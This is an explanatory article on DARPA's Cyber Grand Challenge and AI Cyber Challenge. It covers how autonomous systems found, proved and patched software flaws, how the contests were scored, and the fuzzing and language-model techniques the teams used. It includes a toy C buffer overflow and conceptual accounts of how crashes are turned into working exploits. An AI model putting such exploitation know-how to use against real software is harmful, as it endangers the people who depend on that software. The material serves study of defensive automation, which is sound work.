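# DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge as evidence on autonomous software defense

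## What the two contests asked of machines and how they ended

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge (2013 to 2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025) as public competitions. Teams spent a year or more building each competing program, which DARPA calls a cyber reasoning system. During play, these systems had to find, prove and patch software vulnerabilities without human help.

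The contests are among the few large public trials of autonomous remediation, in which a machine repairs a vulnerability without a person approving the individual fix. Software maintainers normally read a fix before they accept it. Whether they could safely stop depends on how often the machines' fixes are right and what the wrong ones break.

### One small flaw and the vocabulary around it

A few lines of the programming language C are enough to introduce most of the terms.

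```c
void handle(const char *msg) {
    char name[16];
    if (strncmp(msg, "HELO", 4) == 0)
        strcpy(name, msg + 4);
}
```

The program sets aside 16 bytes of memory for a visitor's name. If a message starts with HELO, the program copies everything after those four letters into that space without checking the length. The space holds at most 15 letters, since one byte has to mark the end, so a 200-letter name runs over into neighboring memory, where the program may keep the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker who picks the letters carefully can sometimes write a new address there and take control.

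This is a buffer overflow, and it is a vulnerability because an attacker can use it. A proof of vulnerability is an input that demonstrates the flaw, for example by crashing the program or making it leak data. Here, HELO followed by 200 letters would be enough. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. Here, it would be a length check before the copy. A bad patch is just as easy to write. For example, a line that throws away every message starting with HELO prevents the crash, but it also stops visitors from giving their names. Programmers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work.

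Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs to find those that make it fail. Random guessing would produce the letters HELO about once in four billion tries, so practical fuzzers start from sample messages and keep any variant that reaches new code. Symbolic execution instead treats the input as a set of unknowns. It collects the conditions the input must meet for the program to follow a chosen path (for example, the first four bytes must spell HELO and more than 15 must follow), then solves for a message that meets them. However, the number of paths grows very quickly with the size of the program.

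Two more tools matter mainly for the second contest. Much real software consists of libraries, which run only when another program calls them, so testers write a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to one part of a larger program, such as the function above. An overflow of a single byte may do no visible harm, so testers also add a sanitizer, instrumentation that stops the program and reports the problem when it detects a given kind of error. With a suitable sanitizer, a 16-letter name is enough to expose the flaw.

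### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA announced the first contest on October 22, 2013. The agency modeled it on its earlier races for driverless vehicles, combined with capture the flag, a game in which security experts attack one another's software and defend their own (DARPA, 2013). Mike Walker, the program manager, wanted to cut the time needed to patch a newly discovered flaw from days to seconds. Fuzzers and symbolic execution already existed, but one team of entrants wrote in Phrack's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) that these tools captured only part of a hacker's skill and served to assist people. The contest required machines to work without human help.

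Of 104 teams that registered, 28 reached the qualifying event on June 3, 2015, according to DARPA (2015). Their systems had 24 hours to analyze 131 programs, while human players would typically get 48 hours for about ten. Each system submitted repaired programs and proofs for the organizers to test, and the teams did not attack each other at this stage.

DARPA reported that the teams had together fixed all 590 flaws that the programs' authors knew of, but this combined total is weak evidence of how any one machine performed. Finding flaws was also harder than the total suggests. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) reports that the teams found flaws in just over 99 of the 131 programs. Teams could fix more flaws than they found because general hardening of a program can block a flaw that no one has located. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand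 Challenge* (2015) reports that its own entry found flaws in 65 programs and rewrote 94, but did not make the final. The top seven teams advanced, and each received $750,000 to prepare.

The final took place in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, alongside the hacking conference DEF CON. According to timestamps in *Cyber Grand Challenge*, Lunge Technology's archive of the contest data, play lasted nine hours and twelve minutes over 96 rounds, or a little under six minutes per round.

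The software was artificial in two respects. It ran on DECREE, a platform that DARPA developed for automated capture the flag, according to the abstract of Walker's USENIX talk, *Machine vs. Machine*. Slides by the finalist team Shellphish describe a Linux-inspired environment with only seven system calls, the requests that a program can make of its operating system, compared with several hundred in Linux. The programs were also written for the contest, so that no system could have encountered them before. One of them, which Jason Rogers documented, was a game that returned a list of moves to a player who won. If the player had first filled the list with 512 bytes of moves, the game also returned secret data stored beside it, so a system had to work out how to win in order to prove the flaw.

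The systems received binaries, the machine code a processor executes, without the source code that programmers write. For each binary, a system could upload a patched replacement and submit proofs of vulnerability to launch against a named rival. According to *House Rules*, an account by the organizers (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), each system could also download its rivals' replacement binaries from the previous round and search them for remaining holes. Whenever a team replaced a binary, the service was down for one round. In one round logged in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Scores as of this round*, for example, DeepRed and TECHx proved a flaw in one program for the first time, ForAllSecure proved one in another, four teams replaced a third program, and the organizers added a new one.

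Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the Cyber Grand Challenge and its $2 million prize, according to DARPA (2016). Xandra came second and won $1 million for TECHx, a team from the software firm GrammaTech and the University of Virginia. Mechanical Phish came third and won $750,000 for Shellphish, a group of graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

The final scores were close. *The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016) calculates from the raw score files that Mayhem scored 270,042 points, Xandra 262,036 and Mechanical Phish 254,452. The last of the seven entrants finished an eighth below the winner. Much of this closeness comes from rules that kept awarding points for services nobody had successfully attacked. fuzyll estimates that an entrant that did nothing would have scored 258,500, enough for third place.

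Successful attacks were uncommon. Price and colleagues report that the systems proved vulnerabilities in 20 of the 82 programs fielded, although the organizers had planted at least one flaw in each. *Re: DARPA CGC Recap* (Stortz, 2017) quotes a message from Chris Eagle, one of the organizers, who counted at least five programs among the 20 in which the machines had found flaws that the programs' authors never intended.

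### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA launched its second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in 2023 with ARPA-H, a health research agency. By then large language models, systems trained on huge amounts of text, could read and write program code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied models, computing credits or technical help. The new contest used open-source projects that hospitals, utilities and most of the internet rely on, rather than the small programs built for the first contest.

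In the August 2024 semifinal, DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins and the document parser Apache Tika. The organizers had planted vulnerabilities in this software. The systems found 22 of them and patched 15, eleven in C code and four in Java. They also found one bug in SQLite3 that the organizers had not planted. Seven teams advanced to the final. Each received $2 million and had to release its system as open source after the final.

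*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the final and draws on the organizers' database and the code of all seven finalists. The researchers include members of three finalist teams and of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organized the competition, and the winning team paid for part of the work. The account is therefore not independent, but the researchers could check results that nobody else could see.

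The scored round lasted 142.7 hours, about six days, after three unscored rehearsals. Each team had up to $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The organizers' server sent tasks to each system, which sent back answers. In a technical recap, lkmidas (2025) stresses that only the server and the system took part in this exchange. The tasks were modeled on how developers work. A full scan covered an entire project, as before a new release, while a delta scan covered a set of changes, as when a developer proposes new code. A system could submit proofs of vulnerability and patches, judge whether a warning from another analysis tool was genuine, and group its findings into one report per flaw.

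Of the 53 such challenges, five lacked a harness and did not count, leaving 48 from 24 projects. Fourteen of the projects were in C and ten in Java, and they ranged in size from libexif, a photo-metadata library of 16,000 lines, to the network analyzer Wireshark, with 4.9 million. The scored challenges contained 63 known vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Eight challenges had no planted flaw and were used only to look for real ones. The organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand, drawing on historical bugs, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. A few of the 63 were real flaws that the organizers found by chance during preparation, so the usual label "synthetic" is slightly inaccurate.

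Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points and received $4 million. Trail of Bits, which had missed the 2016 final, came second with 219.4 points and received $3 million. Theori, a team of American and South Korean researchers, came third with 210.7 points and received $1.5 million. The remaining four were All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain (153.7), Shellphish (135.9), 42-b3yond-6ug (105.0) and Lacrosse (9.6). Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to whether their systems kept running, so the ranking is a poor guide to which team had the best methods for finding or fixing flaws.

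The two finals differed in more than the software.

| | Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 82 small programs written for the contest | 53 challenges made from real open-source projects |
| Source code | None; systems worked on machine code | Full source code in C and Java |
| Opponents | Six rivals, which could attack each service and inspect each patched program | No attacks between teams, but organizers tested patches against proofs from all teams |
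| Live services | Yes; faults and slowdowns cost points while play went on | No; systems submitted patches as changes to source code |
| Who runs the patched program | The organizers, who put it into service on the team's own host | Nobody puts it into service; the organizers build and test it for scoring |

The last two rows matter most for autonomous remediation. In 2016 the organizers' infrastructure team ran whatever a system uploaded, as a team member explained in Forensic Focus' *CGC Monitor*. No one reviewed the patch first, and the system was left with the result, including any damage to its own service. This was real deployment, but the programs were toys. The 2025 systems wrote patches for programs that people depend on, but none of the patches went into operation during the contest, so neither final involved unsupervised repair of real software in use.

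### What the 2025 totals count

DARPA first announced that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities (77%) and patched 43 (61%). CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* and others reported those percentages, which still circulate. The organizers later recounted the planted vulnerabilities and got 63. The numbers found and patched stayed the same, so the percentages rose to 86% and 68%.

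DARPA's corrected announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), introduces a new confusion by stating in the main text that teams patched "68% of the vulnerabilities identified". The teams' systems patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of the 63 planted but 80% of the 54 identified. The editor's note at the bottom of the same page uses the right denominator.

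*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the award-ceremony slides by DARPA's program manager, Carney, reports that systems in the semifinal found 37% and patched 25% of the 59 planted flaws. In the final a year later, the share of planted flaws that were patched nearly tripled, but the share of found flaws that were patched rose only from 68% (15 of 22) to 80% (43 of 54). Most of the improvement was therefore in finding flaws. The comparison is rough because the projects were different and the semifinal gave a team credit for a patch only if it had proved the flaw itself, a condition the organizers dropped for the final.

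These totals combine the results of seven teams. A flaw counts as patched if any one system patched it, so a project that adopted a single system should expect less. The accuracy figures of Zhang and colleagues imply 31 correct patches for Team Atlanta, 19 for Trail of Bits and one for Lacrosse. These counts exclude duplicates and incorrect patches, and some teams submitted more incorrect patches than correct ones.

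The systems also found zero-days, which are real vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maintainers. In August 2025, DARPA reported 18 real vulnerabilities, six in C and twelve in Java, and 11 patches, but Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct zero-days in ten projects, with 12 of them patched.

Neither source explains the difference. The most likely reason is timing, since Carney described his figures as incomplete until the reports to maintainers had gone through, while Zhang and colleagues had a database that the organizers kept updating. The counts may also differ because DARPA counted patches and the later study counted vulnerabilities with a patch. The seven extra zero-days do not appear to be the seven planted flaws that disappeared in the recount. The number of planted flaws found stayed at 54, so apparently no system had found the seven that dropped out. The later count is the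 better one to use, but on either count the systems found more real flaws than they fixed.

DARPA's figures show that the systems did about equally well in C and Java on planted flaws, but their 11 patches for real flaws in the August count were all for Java code, with none for the six flaws in C. One of those six, in the Linux component systemd, was not strictly new, because its maintainers had found and patched it in parallel. Six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they are a reason not to assume that the 80% figure applies to flaws nobody planted.

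Two averages from the announcement should also be read with care. The first is 45 minutes per patch, down from two hours at the semifinal. It covers only patches that systems submitted, so flaws they never patched do not raise it. Neither the announcement nor the slides define when the timing starts. The rules also gave more points for early submissions, so the speed partly reflects what the teams optimized for. The timing ended at submission, and a maintainer would still have to review and release the patch.

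The second average is $152 per task, which DARPA compared with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Carney's slides define a task as any single success (a proof, a patch, a judgment on a warning or a grouped report) rather than a whole challenge. Dividing the slides' total spending on computing and models, $359,000, by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues list fewer than 600 submissions, right and wrong, after excluding duplicates. The average probably counts duplicates, which would lower it. Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

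A bounty normally pays for a flaw only once, so the comparison makes the machines look cheaper than they are. Dividing the entire $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. That is too high as a price for a patch, since the money also paid for finding flaws, for the zero-days and for seven teams doing the same work in parallel. But neither the $8,300 nor the $152 includes the cost of the engineers who built the systems.

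## How the rules turned a patch into points

In both contests, the organizers automated most of the judging. A system lost points for a bad patch only if a check caught it, so every later figure on accuracy or damage depends on what the checks could detect.

Price and colleagues, who designed the 2016 scoring, ruled out expert judgment because the machines would submit more work than people could grade. They also wanted rules that favored no particular method, gave teams no reason to collude, and imposed the pressures that security products face in real use. DARPA took public comments on the scoring before settling on the algorithms, according to Lunge Technology's archive.

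The greeting program from the previous section can be used to test the rules. A careless programmer could write bad patches that are subtler than throwing away every greeting. Refusing only names over 100 letters would stop the 200-letter attack but not a 50-letter one. Cutting every name to eight letters would be safe, but it would mangle longer names that the program used to accept.

### The 2016 formula

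For each program, the score was a product of three terms:

```
score = availability × security × evaluation
```

Price and colleagues calculated the score by multiplying three terms, availability, security and evaluation, so that a system could not win by excelling at only one. Availability, from 0 to 1, measured whether the patched program still worked and how many computing resources it used. Security measured how well the program withstood attacks. Evaluation rewarded a system for proving flaws itself.

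To measure function, the organizers used a generator supplied by the person who wrote each program. It could produce thousands of test cases, each with an input and a check on the reply. The functionality score depended on how many of these tests the replacement binary passed, compared with the original. A patch that discarded every greeting would fail any test that involved one. The eight-letter patch would fail only if the generator produced longer names, which is likely with thousands of tests but not certain.

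The organizers measured a patched program's performance by comparing its memory use, processor time and file size with those of the original. They divided the growth in file size by four and counted only the worst of the three figures. In the qualifier, an overhead of up to 10% carried no penalty, while 100% or more reduced availability to zero. A file could therefore grow by 40% without penalty.

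For the final, the organizers cut the overhead a patch could add without penalty to 5%, in line with what industry expected of a defense companies could readily adopt. They also added elapsed time to the performance measurements, because systems could now place a network filter in front of a service, and a filter slows replies without using the service's own processor time.

Availability was the lower of the functionality and performance scores. Both scores fell faster than linearly, so that small faults would separate the better teams. Because only the lower score counted, a patch that had already lost 30% for slowness could break some functions without losing anything more.

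The availability score was supposed to favor repairs aimed at the specific flaw, but its performance measure kept it from doing so reliably on very small programs. Price and colleagues note that a single extra page of memory could reduce availability to zero. The organizers had padded the programs with useless data and computation to lessen this effect, but a team that noticed the padding could delete it and use the saved memory and computation for general hardening.

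Teams also had to guess exactly how their patches would be measured. *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, DARPA's walk-through for entrants, gave only approximate measurements and warned that the events would use more precise metrics. The organizers withheld the details partly to prevent gaming, but Price and colleagues later concluded that this left too much ambiguity and that some teams had modeled the overhead incorrectly. Systems may therefore have lost some availability in the final because teams guessed wrong about the scoring, rather than because the systems couldn't write patches with less overhead.

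### How the security term changed between the qualifier and the final

In the qualifier, each program's author had to supply a proof for every planted vulnerability, and the organizers ran these proofs against each replacement. A replacement that stopped none of them scored zero for security, and therefore zero overall. Otherwise the score was

```
security = 1 + ½ × (reference + consensus)
```

Here "reference" is a score of up to 1 for how well the replacement withstood the authors' proofs. "Consensus" is 1 if it also stopped every proof that rival teams had submitted, and 0 otherwise. A patch that stopped all the authors' proofs but missed one from a rival scored 1.5 instead of 2. The greeting patch that allowed names of up to 100 letters could lose points on either measure.

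The organizers gave the authors' proofs this decisive role to prevent cheating. Anyone could register for the qualifier, so a team could have entered under several names, submitted attacks from the fake entrants and collected points for blocking those attacks.

The evaluation term was 2 for a system that proved a flaw in the original program and 1 otherwise. A perfect patch with a proof therefore earned 4 points, a perfect patch alone earned 2, and a proof alone earned nothing.

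The final did not use authors' proofs. Security was 2 for a round if no rival proved a flaw in the system's version of a program, and 1 if at least one did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the system had successfully attacked through that program. The organizers multiplied the result by 100, which gives the maximum of 400 points per program per round listed on MIT Lincoln Laboratory's round pages.

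Price and colleagues dropped the authors' proofs because they expected teams to keep changing their programs in response to attacks, so a fixed set of proofs would stop working after the first round. As a result, full marks for security no longer showed that a patch worked. An unpatched service that nobody attacked earned the same 2 as a well-patched one, which is why the do-nothing baseline scored so high. The designers later wrote that keeping the authors' proofs might have encouraged more patching and demonstrated it better.

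A successful attack also required more in the final than in the qualifier, where crashing the program was enough. In the final, an attacker had to either crash the program with chosen values in the processor's registers, as a stand-in for taking control, or extract four bytes of secret data. A patch that only turned a takeover into an ordinary crash would therefore have kept its full security score.

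For these reasons, the qualifier is better evidence than the final on whether the 2016 machines fixed flaws, but the final better shows the downsides of their fixes.

### When a patch was worth installing in 2016

In the final, each replacement took the program down for one round, which set its availability to zero. This downtime was the main factor in deciding whether to patch. The organizers imposed it to give rivals time to inspect the new version and to imitate real operations, where downtime is expensive.

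Suppose a system launches no attacks, so its evaluation term stays at 1, and a rival breaks into one of its services every round. Without a patch, the service earns 100 points a round. If the system installs a patch that stops the attack, the service earns nothing for one round and then 200 points times its availability in each later round.

| Rounds, counting the replacement round | No patch | Patch, availability 1 | Patch, availability 0.75 | Patch, availability 0.5 |
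|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 600 | 450 | 300 |

A perfect patch matches the broken service's total score after two rounds, or less than 12 minutes of play, and leads from the third. For a patch with availability *a*, the totals are equal after 2*a* / (2*a* − 1) rounds, which is three rounds at 0.75 and six at 0.6. A patch that halves availability scores the same 100 points a round as the broken service, so it never recovers the points lost during replacement.

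A system's own attacks do not change these break-even points, because the evaluation term multiplies both sides of the comparison equally. They do increase the loss from a round of downtime, because the system also forfeits any points it would have earned by attacking rivals through the same program.

If nobody attacks the service, patching it always lowers the team's score. The unpatched program earns 200 points a round, so a team that replaces it loses 200 points at once, plus more in every later round if the patch reduces availability.

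A system had no way to determine in advance which services its rivals would break into, so it had to choose between patching early and waiting. Patching early lost 200 points. Waiting lost nothing if no attack succeeded, but if one did and the system replaced the program in the next round, it lost 300 points (100 in the round of the attack and 200 during the replacement). With perfect patches, patching early was therefore the better choice only if the chance of a successful attack was above two in three.

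The systems proved flaws in 20 of the 82 programs, or 24%. At that rate, patching early was the better policy only if waiting would have left an attacked service open for more than six rounds. Price and colleagues also conclude that patching only after a successful attack would have scored higher. Their interviews with the teams suggest that the downtime rule led some to delay replacements and to avoid replacing a program twice.

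Holding back a patch was less risky in the final than it would be in ordinary use, because a system received feedback on attacks and knew that they could come from only six rivals. An ordinary operator may never learn of a break-in, and one successful attack can do far more harm than a few minutes of downtime. A system that held back a patch in 2016 may have been playing well, so the absence of a patch is weak evidence about its ability to write one.

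### Points and hidden checks in 2025

The AI Cyber Challenge had no live services, so its organizers needed another way to value a patch. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organizers based points on how much developer time a submission would save, or waste if it was wrong. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) names open-source maintainers and contributors as the intended beneficiaries.

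A patch was worth up to 6 points because it solves the problem directly. A proof of vulnerability was worth up to 2 because someone still has to fix the flaw. A correct judgment on a warning from another analysis tool was worth up to 1. Each value fell linearly to half its maximum by the deadline, so a patch submitted halfway through the time allowed for a challenge earned 4.5 points.

A system could also earn points for a bundle, which grouped its findings on one flaw. A correct bundle added half the combined value of its proof and patch, plus up to 3 points for matching them to a warning, for a maximum of 7. A wrong bundle subtracted its value from the score. Zhang and colleagues put the worst case at minus 7, but DARPA's guide sets the matching bonus to zero for incorrect bundles, which would make it minus 4. If the bundle was wrong because the patch had failed, the system lost only half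 the proof's value, at most 1 point, because a failed patch had no value.

To earn its points, a patch had to pass several checks:

- It had to apply cleanly to the source code, and the patched program had to build.
- It had to pass the functional tests, which could include the project's own public tests and others that the organizers wrote. Systems did not always get a standard way to run these tests themselves.
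- It had to fix at least one known vulnerability by stopping every proof collected for that flaw, from all seven teams and from the challenge's authors.

Testing a patch against the pooled proofs was better than testing it only against the attack it was written to stop. A system whose only proof was the 200-letter greeting might have accepted the patch that refused names over 100 letters, but the organizers would have rejected that patch if any other team had submitted a 50-letter name. The check was weaker when the teams and authors had produced fewer different proofs. If only a flaw's author had proved it, a patch might be tested against a single input.

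Zhang and colleagues report that the organizers had dropped the semifinal's requirement for a system to supply its own proof with a patch, because it held back systems that were good at fixing bugs but weak at finding them.

DARPA also banned what it called Superman defenses, unrealistic patches that hide a problem. Its example was a patch that stops a program from releasing the same memory twice by removing every instruction that releases memory. A system also could not edit the harness or the functional tests to make a patch pass.

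According to the guide, further reviews of quality and integrity would follow the round, but its formula for a patch's value includes no grade for quality. A patch that obeyed the rules, passed the tests and stopped the proofs for one flaw earned the full amount available when it was submitted.

The formula also favored narrow fixes. A single patch that repaired three flaws could earn at most 6 points, while three separate patches could earn 18. The 2016 organizers also wanted targeted repairs, but tried to encourage them by penalizing memory and processor use. In 2025 the speed of the patched program had no effect on the score. DARPA considered recognizing patches that barely reduced performance in some form, but kept this separate from the ranking.

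### How cheap wrong submissions were

The main penalty for bad work in 2025 was the accuracy multiplier, which scaled a system's points on each challenge separately. Zhang and colleagues report that 50% accuracy cost a system 6% of its points on a challenge, and 40% accuracy cost 13%. DARPA's guide gives the formula:

```
multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴
```

Here *r* is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate submissions. At 50% accuracy the multiplier is 1 − 0.0625, a loss of 6.25%, and at 40% it is 1 − 0.1296, a loss of 13%, so the published values fit. The loss is 0.01% at 90% accuracy and 0.4% at 75%. It becomes severe only at very low accuracy, reaching 32% at 25% accuracy.

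DARPA intended the multiplier to cancel any advantage from brute force, where a system submits guesses until one works. Zhang and colleagues describe its curve as a compromise that left teams room to experiment, and in practice it left them plenty of room.

Suppose a system has earned 2 points for a proof and has a patch that may be wrong. Submitting the patch adds 6 points if it is right, but if it is wrong, accuracy falls to 50% and the system loses 0.125 points. Leaving aside bundles and the loss of value over time, the patch is worth submitting if it has a better than 2% chance of being right.

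Further failures lowered the score more, but a system could submit many wrong patches and still gain from a correct one. With one proof, one correct patch and nine wrong ones, it would keep 4.4 of its 8 points, more than twice what the proof alone would have earned. Even with 26 wrong patches alongside the correct one, it would score slightly more than a system that submitted only the proof.

Two details of how accuracy was calculated made the penalty even more lenient. Accuracy combined all four kinds of submission, so correct proofs reduced the effect of wrong patches. A patch that built but failed the functional tests earned no points but did not count as inaccurate. DARPA reasoned that developers normally revise a change after automated tests reject it, and that the systems could not always run the tests themselves. A system whose patch discarded every greeting would have lost only time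 if the tests caught the mistake, and would have earned full marks if they did not.

When a system submitted several patches for one flaw, the organizers generally scored the last one and counted the others as inaccurate, even if they worked. Figures based on these counts may therefore include working patches among the inaccurate ones.

The penalty could still decide a close ranking. Theori lost 16.3 points to it, which dropped the team from second place to third and halved its prize.

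### Downtime in 2016, delay in 2025

The two finals rewarded nearly opposite strategies. In 2016 a system lost points each time it replaced a program, even if the patch was good, and kept losing points in each later round if the new program was slow or broken. It therefore made sense to patch rarely and to be sure of the result. In 2025 a wrong patch lowered a team's score only slightly, but a patch earned fewer points the later it was submitted.

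A 2025 system that submitted a correct proof, a correct patch and a bundle of the two would have scored 12 points. One additional wrong patch would have lowered that score by about 0.05 points. Delaying the correct patch by about 1% of the time allowed, or 15 minutes in a 24-hour challenge, would have had the same effect, because the patch and the bundle both lost value over time. Extra testing that took longer than this and only prevented one wrong submission would have lowered the score.

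A maintainer would probably weigh wrong patches differently, because someone has to read each one, and that can take longer than 15 minutes. The 2025 organizers wanted to reward saving developer time, but their multiplier penalized bad patches very little for the time they waste.

### Which bad patches the checks could miss

| Fault in the patch | 2016 qualifier | 2016 final | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|---|
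| Leaves the flaw open | Zero if it stops none of the authors' proofs; otherwise a lower score | Security halved, but only in rounds with a successful attack | No points, and counts as inaccurate |
| Breaks a function that the tests cover | Lower availability | Lower availability in every round | No points, but no loss of accuracy |
| Makes the program slower or larger | Free up to 10% overhead | Free up to 5% overhead | No effect |
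| Opens a new flaw | Caught only if an existing proof or test triggers it | Rivals can look for it and attack it | Caught only if an existing proof or test triggers it |
| Breaks a function that no test covers | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Only the 2016 final gave anyone a reason to search a patched program for new flaws. Price and colleagues found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that a rival had accidentally introduced. This is weak evidence that the patches added no flaws, since the same teams failed to prove any flaw in three-quarters of the original programs.

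The 2025 organizers tested each patch alone against the original code, so two patches could each pass and still conflict when a maintainer applied both. In 2016 the organizers ran the whole replacement binary, so they tested all the changes in it together.

The most serious gap for the 2025 results is that a patch could damage functions no test covers, because real projects have many more functions than the small programs of 2016 and their tests were not designed to catch every bad repair. Zhang and colleagues measured this gap in a separate experiment by having two coding agents write patches for the contest's flaws. Of the patches that built, stopped the proof and passed the functional tests, expert reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. These percentages do not carry over to the contest, because the agents were simpler than most of the finalists' systems and proofs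 from all seven teams might have caught some of the patches. But they show that many patches can pass this kind of automatic check and still be incorrect.

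## How the systems found and proved vulnerabilities

In the 2016 final, a system could repair a flaw without finding it. Mechanical Phish produced hardened versions of 78 of the 82 programs without needing a crash, as its builders explain in Phrack. In 2025 most patches started from a proof of vulnerability, so a system usually did not repair a flaw it could not trigger.

### Fuzzing and symbolic execution in 2016

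All seven finalists used the same fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), according to Phrack. AFL decides which inputs to keep by recording the jumps they cause between blocks of code. It gets stuck at conditions such as the check for HELO in the greeting program.

Stephens, Grosen and colleagues (2016), in *Driller*, combined AFL with symbolic execution to get past such conditions, and Mechanical Phish used the result. On the greeting program, the loop would work like this:

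1. AFL tries many messages, but none starts with HELO, so none reaches the faulty copy.
2. The symbolic executor follows one of these messages through the program, with every byte fixed at the value AFL chose.
3. At the check, it frees the bytes and asks a constraint solver for a message that takes the other branch. The solver returns one that starts with HELO.
4. AFL varies the new message, including its length, until the program crashes.

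Fixing the bytes means that most of the trace takes little computation. The symbolic executor also follows only the inputs that AFL has kept, which avoids most of the path explosion.

*Driller* reports finding as many vulnerabilities in 126 programs from the qualifier as the top-scoring team found in the same time. The fuzzer AFL alone crashed 68 programs. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16, including three that AFL had not. Running the two separately would have crashed 71 programs, while combining them in a loop crashed 77. AFL got stuck on 41 programs, and the symbolic executor produced useful new inputs for only 13 of them.

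Mayhem divided the work in a similar way, although its developers put most of their effort into the symbolic executor, which ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* calls the system's core. According to ForAllSecure, fuzzing ran continuously in the background at hundreds of tests per second, while symbolic execution, which could take seconds or longer per run, analyzed only some of the runs. Copying the program's state at every branch fills memory, and rerunning the program from the start for every path wastes time, so the early research version that Cha (2012) describes alternated between the two.

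### From a crash to a working attack

In the final, a crash counted as a takeover only if the attack controlled at least 20 bits of the address of the next instruction and 20 bits of another register. The attack also had to use values agreed with the organizers' server, so a fixed input would not work.

Mechanical Phish had two tools for turning crashes into attacks. The simpler one, PovFuzzer, changed one byte of the input at a time and recorded which registers changed at the crash. In the greeting program, it might find that letters 21 to 24 of an overlong name set the address of the next instruction, so an attack could put the required value in those positions. PovFuzzer was fast, but it failed when the program transformed the input first, for example by multiplying it.

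The other tool, Rex, handled such cases by tracing the crash symbolically and keeping a formula for each register and memory value. Mechanical Phish packed a small constraint solver into its attacks, so each attack could compute the right input once it had the required values. A third tool, Colorguard, looked for flaws that leaked secret data without crashing the program. It treated only the secret data as unknown and checked whether an attacker could recover four bytes of it from the output.

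To build an attack, these tools only had to establish which registers and memory an attacker controlled when the program crashed, not what caused the flaw. This gave a patching tool little to work with beyond the location of the crash. *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017) shows that TECHx's Xandra used confirmed crash locations to make narrow patches, which it combined with general hardening. Xandra used 80% of its computing power for offense and 10% for defense.

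Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but generated attacks for only 15, partly because of bugs in its own software. The 2016 finalists could therefore crash more programs than the 20 in which they proved flaws. Comparing that 20 directly with the 54 of 63 planted flaws found in 2025 is misleading, because it leaves out those other crashes and because a proof could be much simpler in 2025.

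### Fuzzers and language models in 2025

According to *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the report on Team Atlanta's winning system, a proof in 2025 was an input to one of the supplied harnesses that caused a crash, an exception or, where the organizers had configured it, a timeout. In a delta scan, the change under review had to have introduced the flaw. The projects came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, and already had most of the harnesses and sanitizers they needed.

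All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel, and five started them with inputs collected before the contest. According to Zhang and colleagues, six systems used language models to write more starting inputs. A model read the harness, inferred what kind of input it needed and usually wrote a Python script to produce one. Four systems also used a model when a fuzzer could not get past a condition in the code. Systems in 2016 used symbolic execution for this, and of the seven, only Team Atlanta's still did.

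Five systems had a separate pipeline in which language models looked for flaws directly. Typically, agents, which are language models that can run tools and act on the results, first read the code, often alongside warnings from conventional analysis tools, and listed suspected flaws. Theori ranked its list by the probabilities that the model assigned to its own answers, while Shellphish combined weighted votes from several tools and models. An agent then took one suspected flaw, wrote and ran a script to generate an input, and revised the script if the input didn't trigger the flaw. Depending on the system, the agent could consult logs, a debugger or a record of which code had run.

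Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish split this second stage between two agents, one to find an input that reached the suspect code and the other to make that code fail. Trail of Bits skipped the list of suspect code and had its agent judge the code while writing the input. Lacrosse made a list but used it only to write patches.

All five teams with such agents passed the agents' inputs to the fuzzers, including those that failed. A few random changes could turn a nearly correct input into a proof. Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish also sent information from the fuzzers to the agents, so that an agent could start from an input that had already reached the suspect code.

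One flaw in curl, a program for transferring data over networks, shows what a language model could add. The curl harness reads its input as a series of records, each with a type, a length and content. A random change to a length can make the harness misread everything that follows. The code also reached the flaw through a function pointer, an address the program looks up while running, so the source did not directly show which function the program would call. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, plain fuzzing did not find the flaw, but competing systems did. The researchers attribute the systems' success to extracting the format from the source code and generating valid records. Fixing the flaw was easier than finding it, because it was a planted backdoor that a patch could delete.

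### How much plain fuzzing could find

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing, without language models, on the contest's planted flaws to separate the easy ones from the hard ones. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours, repeated the experiment three times, and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it.

| Planted flaws | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
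| In the scored challenges | 40 | 23 | 63 |
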